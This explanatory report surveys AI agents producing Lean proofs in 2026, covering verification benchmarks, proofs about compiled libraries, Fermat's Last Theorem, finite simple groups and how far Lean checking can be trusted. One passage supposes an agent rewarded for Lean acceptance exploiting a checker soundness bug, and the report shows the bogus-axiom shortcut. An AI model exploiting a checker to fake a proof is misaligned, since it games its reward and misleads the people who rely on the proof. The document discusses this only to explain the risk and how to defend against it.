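By October 2026, agents had also proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), a proof took a median of three minutes and cost about a dollar, and no Lean proofs of these theorems had existed for the models to memorize. VeriContest's developers had found that proofs were the main obstacle for the best models, but with Lean's feedback they no longer were, at least when the benchmark supplied the specification. It was still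 unclear whether the result would carry over to commercial code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

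## 2026: from single functions to whole libraries and large proofs

Each task in CLEVER or VERINA concerns one short program. A prover that handles such tasks might still fail on a library with thousands of interacting parts, or on a theorem whose proof fills hundreds of journal articles. In 2026, researchers tried AI agents on both, in harder benchmarks and in projects that were not benchmarks. The agents built very large proofs but were much less reliable at deciding what to prove.

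### VeriBench

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues) starts from a working Python program instead of an English description or a finished specification. The agent receives a file with a docstring, an implementation and tests. It has to rewrite the program in Lean, decide which theorems about it are worth stating, and prove them.

Of the 884 tasks, 56 come from HumanEval and 32 from Python's standard library. The largest group is 460 computer security tasks, nearly all in pairs of one safe and one vulnerable version. Another 282 represent fields such as aerospace, medical devices and cryptography.

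The main score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

```
skill score = (T · P · C)^(1/3)
```

*T* measures whether Lean accepts the file as well-formed, *P* whether the theorems have proofs without `sorry`, and *C* how much of the reference theorems' content the agent's theorems cover. The score is the geometric mean of the three, so one low value lowers it sharply. An agent with 1 on *T* and *P* but 0.1 on *C* would have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.46.

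Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.29, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22, and Leanstral v2 scored 0.10. Lean accepted every file that Codex and Claude Code wrote, but their coverage was at most 0.105. An agent with coverage of 0.105 would score 0.47 even if its proofs were perfect.

Miranda and colleagues also report a five-part score, on which Codex gets 0.42. The two extra parts measure the quality of the benchmark's own reference solutions, so they raise the score without any improvement in the agent's work. Their combined value is about 0.72, which means some reference solutions fail their own tests or lack complete proofs.

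The coverage figures are approximate. A language model judged them, and its ratings correlated at 0.70 with those of five people after calibration, up from 0.52. The scores also come from 176 Lean test items, not all 884 tasks. Agents had to guess which properties the human curator considered important, so some of the gap may reflect disagreement rather than oversight. Even so, agents that always produced valid Lean rarely stated the theorems that mattered, and Miranda and colleagues conclude that choosing theorems is at least as serious an obstacle as proving them.

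### VeriSoftBench and Aleph

VeriSoftBench tests proofs inside existing software projects. A prover can't rely only on Lean's standard library, because the theorems use definitions and lemmas that the project's programmers wrote.

The best published score belongs to Aleph, a prover from the company Logical Intelligence. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) compares it with Harmonic's Aristotle on three benchmarks:

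| Benchmark | Aleph | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA (single programs) | 100% | 96.8% |
| VeriSoftBench (100 tasks from software projects) | 94% | 69% |
| Lean-eval (60 tasks in formalizing mathematics) | 52% | 45% |

The two systems were 3 points apart on VERINA and 25 points apart on VeriSoftBench. VERINA was too close to saturated to reveal the larger difference. Aleph had a perfect score on VERINA but solved only 31 of the 60 Lean-eval tasks. It had also solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. According to the company, other provers had scored below 2% on PutnamBench the previous summer.

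VERINA's developers confirmed Aleph's result on their benchmark. The VeriSoftBench comparison comes from the maker of the winning system, which left the technical details to a later post, so it is unclear whether Aleph and Aristotle had similar amounts of computation.

### Proofs about 123 compiled libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries that people already use. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced the project on October 22, 2026.

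The libraries are all part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Each library has one or more fuzzing entry points, which are small programs that pass the generated input to the library's functions.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the exact property proved is that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of an array) or a failed assertion. Neither fuzzing nor unit tests can establish this for every input.

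The proofs apply to the machine instructions that a compiler produces, not to the source code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that this means nobody has to trust the compiler, and compilers have many bugs. But the proofs rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs a program. They don't cover the same library compiled for another kind of processor, because its instructions are different.

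OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Single-function benchmarks could not have shown whether a model could do this, because their proofs never have to follow thousands of instructions that read and change the same memory.

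People did the work that VeriBench's agents found hard. According to OpenNET, the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications, which Claude then proved. This means programmers had already chosen the entry points, and the property was the same for every library.

That property is also weak. The version of `incr_list` with the absolute value would satisfy it, because it returns wrong answers without crashing. Such mistakes are called logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. In one case, the team did prove that the output was right. OpenNET reports that Claude verified the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, against the published standard for its data format.

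In November, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified more demanding properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, also at the level of machine code. One of these properties is that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. No existing test contained a specification for that, so people guided an agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for the proofs on their own. Lean checks the resulting proofs, about 6.5 million lines, but people have to judge whether the underlying specifications and processor model, about 26,000 lines, are right.

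### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, launched a community project in 2024 to write a proof in Lean, and mathematicians expected it to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished a Lean proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

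Anthropic describes the agents as largely autonomous. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, provided the mathematical guidance, occasionally sending instructions such as which theorem to finish soon. Claude Code had needed much more supervision when it was new. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed a human "project manager".

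Still, the agents relied on human work beyond Peng's instructions. They followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument, so they did not have to discover the proof. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had built with colleagues at Columbia University. It maps all the theorem statements and how they depend on each other, so an agent can see what to prove next. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, which helps agents find and reuse one another's results.

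The run used about six billion output tokens to produce 30,300 theorems, or about 200,000 tokens per theorem. That is less than the 350,000 tokens per problem that Ye and colleagues had allowed in one of their VERINA experiments, so the average theorem may have taken no more work than a hard benchmark problem.

The benchmarks could not have shown whether agents could make thousands of such results fit together, because their tasks are separate and a failure on one has no effect on the rest. The final proof uses 29,500 theorems. A system that proved 99% of them would leave 295 gaps, and a single gap is enough to leave the main theorem unproved. The agents had to recognize when an approach would not work and find another.

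Buzzard thinks the result adds nothing to mathematics itself but shows a lot about what formalization can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a theorem that lists all the simple ones. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

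韩 (2026) reported on September 3 in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a team led by Tsinghua University had used AI to formalize four major theorems from this proof in seven months. One researcher said the full classification was still very far off. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete proof in Lean, which had taken 24 days and ran to 43.1 million lines.

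People directed this project much more closely than the Fermat run. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians managed dozens of agents throughout. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors and includes the agents' initial plan, which divided the work into 108 milestones.

The published proof also contained mistakes. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the literature. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key step in a 1986 paper fails for one group. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to fill the gap with a new theorem.

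A benchmark of short, self-contained theorems gives little information about this kind of work. Aristotle's refutations of 23 VERINA statements had shown that a prover can detect a false claim, but repairing a long argument that depends on a false claim is a different task, and in this case experts helped with the repair.

### What "checked in Lean" establishes

When Lean accepts a proof, it has confirmed that a formal statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. Whether that statement is the theorem people care about is a separate matter. Buzzard explains how to judge such claims in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from November. One of his examples is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks roughly like this:

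```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : Nat, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the definition anyway, because a definition only has to be well-formed. Someone would discover this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. An error that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and doesn't reveal the error.

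The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic used software to confirm that its version matches the one in Mathlib. The statement of the classification is much harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. An AI system wrote the library that contains them, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. It is reasonable to worry that they contain errors, since the audit of CLEVER found that half of 161 short specifications were faulty.

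Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If an exceptional group were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This argument works only for errors that leave groups out. If a definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and could still be provable.

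OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 results came with Lean code. For about 38 of those results, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so a reader can easily misjudge what Lean has checked. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Buzzard had no reason to think that the other results with code would fail his tests, but for many of them nobody had yet run all the tests.

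Running the code to check a large proof can also take more computing power than most readers have at home. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he declined to comment on it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A further risk is an added axiom. Lean lets users declare any statement to be true without proof, so these two lines "prove" the false version of Fermat's theorem:

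```lean
axiom shortcut : Fermat
theorem fermat : Fermat := shortcut
```

This trick is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorry`.

The checker can have errors too. In August 2026, one of Lean's developers published an account of a soundness bug in the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks every proof. Such a bug can let the checker accept a proof of a false statement. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as checked. That problem affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and may be unrelated to the kernel bug.

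A proof is unlikely to depend on such a flaw by accident. An AI agent rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof is a greater concern, because it might find the flaw and exploit it. Rechecking the proof with a corrected version of Lean or an independently written checker makes such an exploit much less likely to go unnoticed.

Verified software can also have bugs in the code that surrounds the verified part. A researcher at kirancodes.me fuzzed a version of zlib verified in Lean and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proofs about zlib did not cover the runtime.

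### Whether specifications are now the harder part

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) forecast that AI would make proofs easy to produce and that the challenge would move to defining the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for the formal verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this has now happened. They give several examples of models that wrote convincing formal statements with the wrong meaning.

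In one case, researchers gave a model the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translated it into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

Researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the algorithm behind Etcd, which passed every check but had little in common with Etcd's actual code. In the same project, formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

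Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same difficulty in practice. Preparing the definitions and theorem statements took more human effort than the proofs. People had to read every line of those definitions and statements, and the team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until they were legible.

For some software, nobody can write a complete specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has exact requirements, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose comfort no formula defines. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

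The reply is that formalization is useful long before the specification is complete. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Claude's work on the 123 libraries revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

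Tolmach and Klaus accept that such bugs are real, and the two positions are compatible. A programmer can confirm a suspected bug by running the actual program on the input that triggers it, even if the formal model that led to it was inaccurate. No such test can confirm that a program has no bugs of a certain kind. That claim is reliable only if the model and the specification behind it are accurate, which somebody still has to check by reading them.
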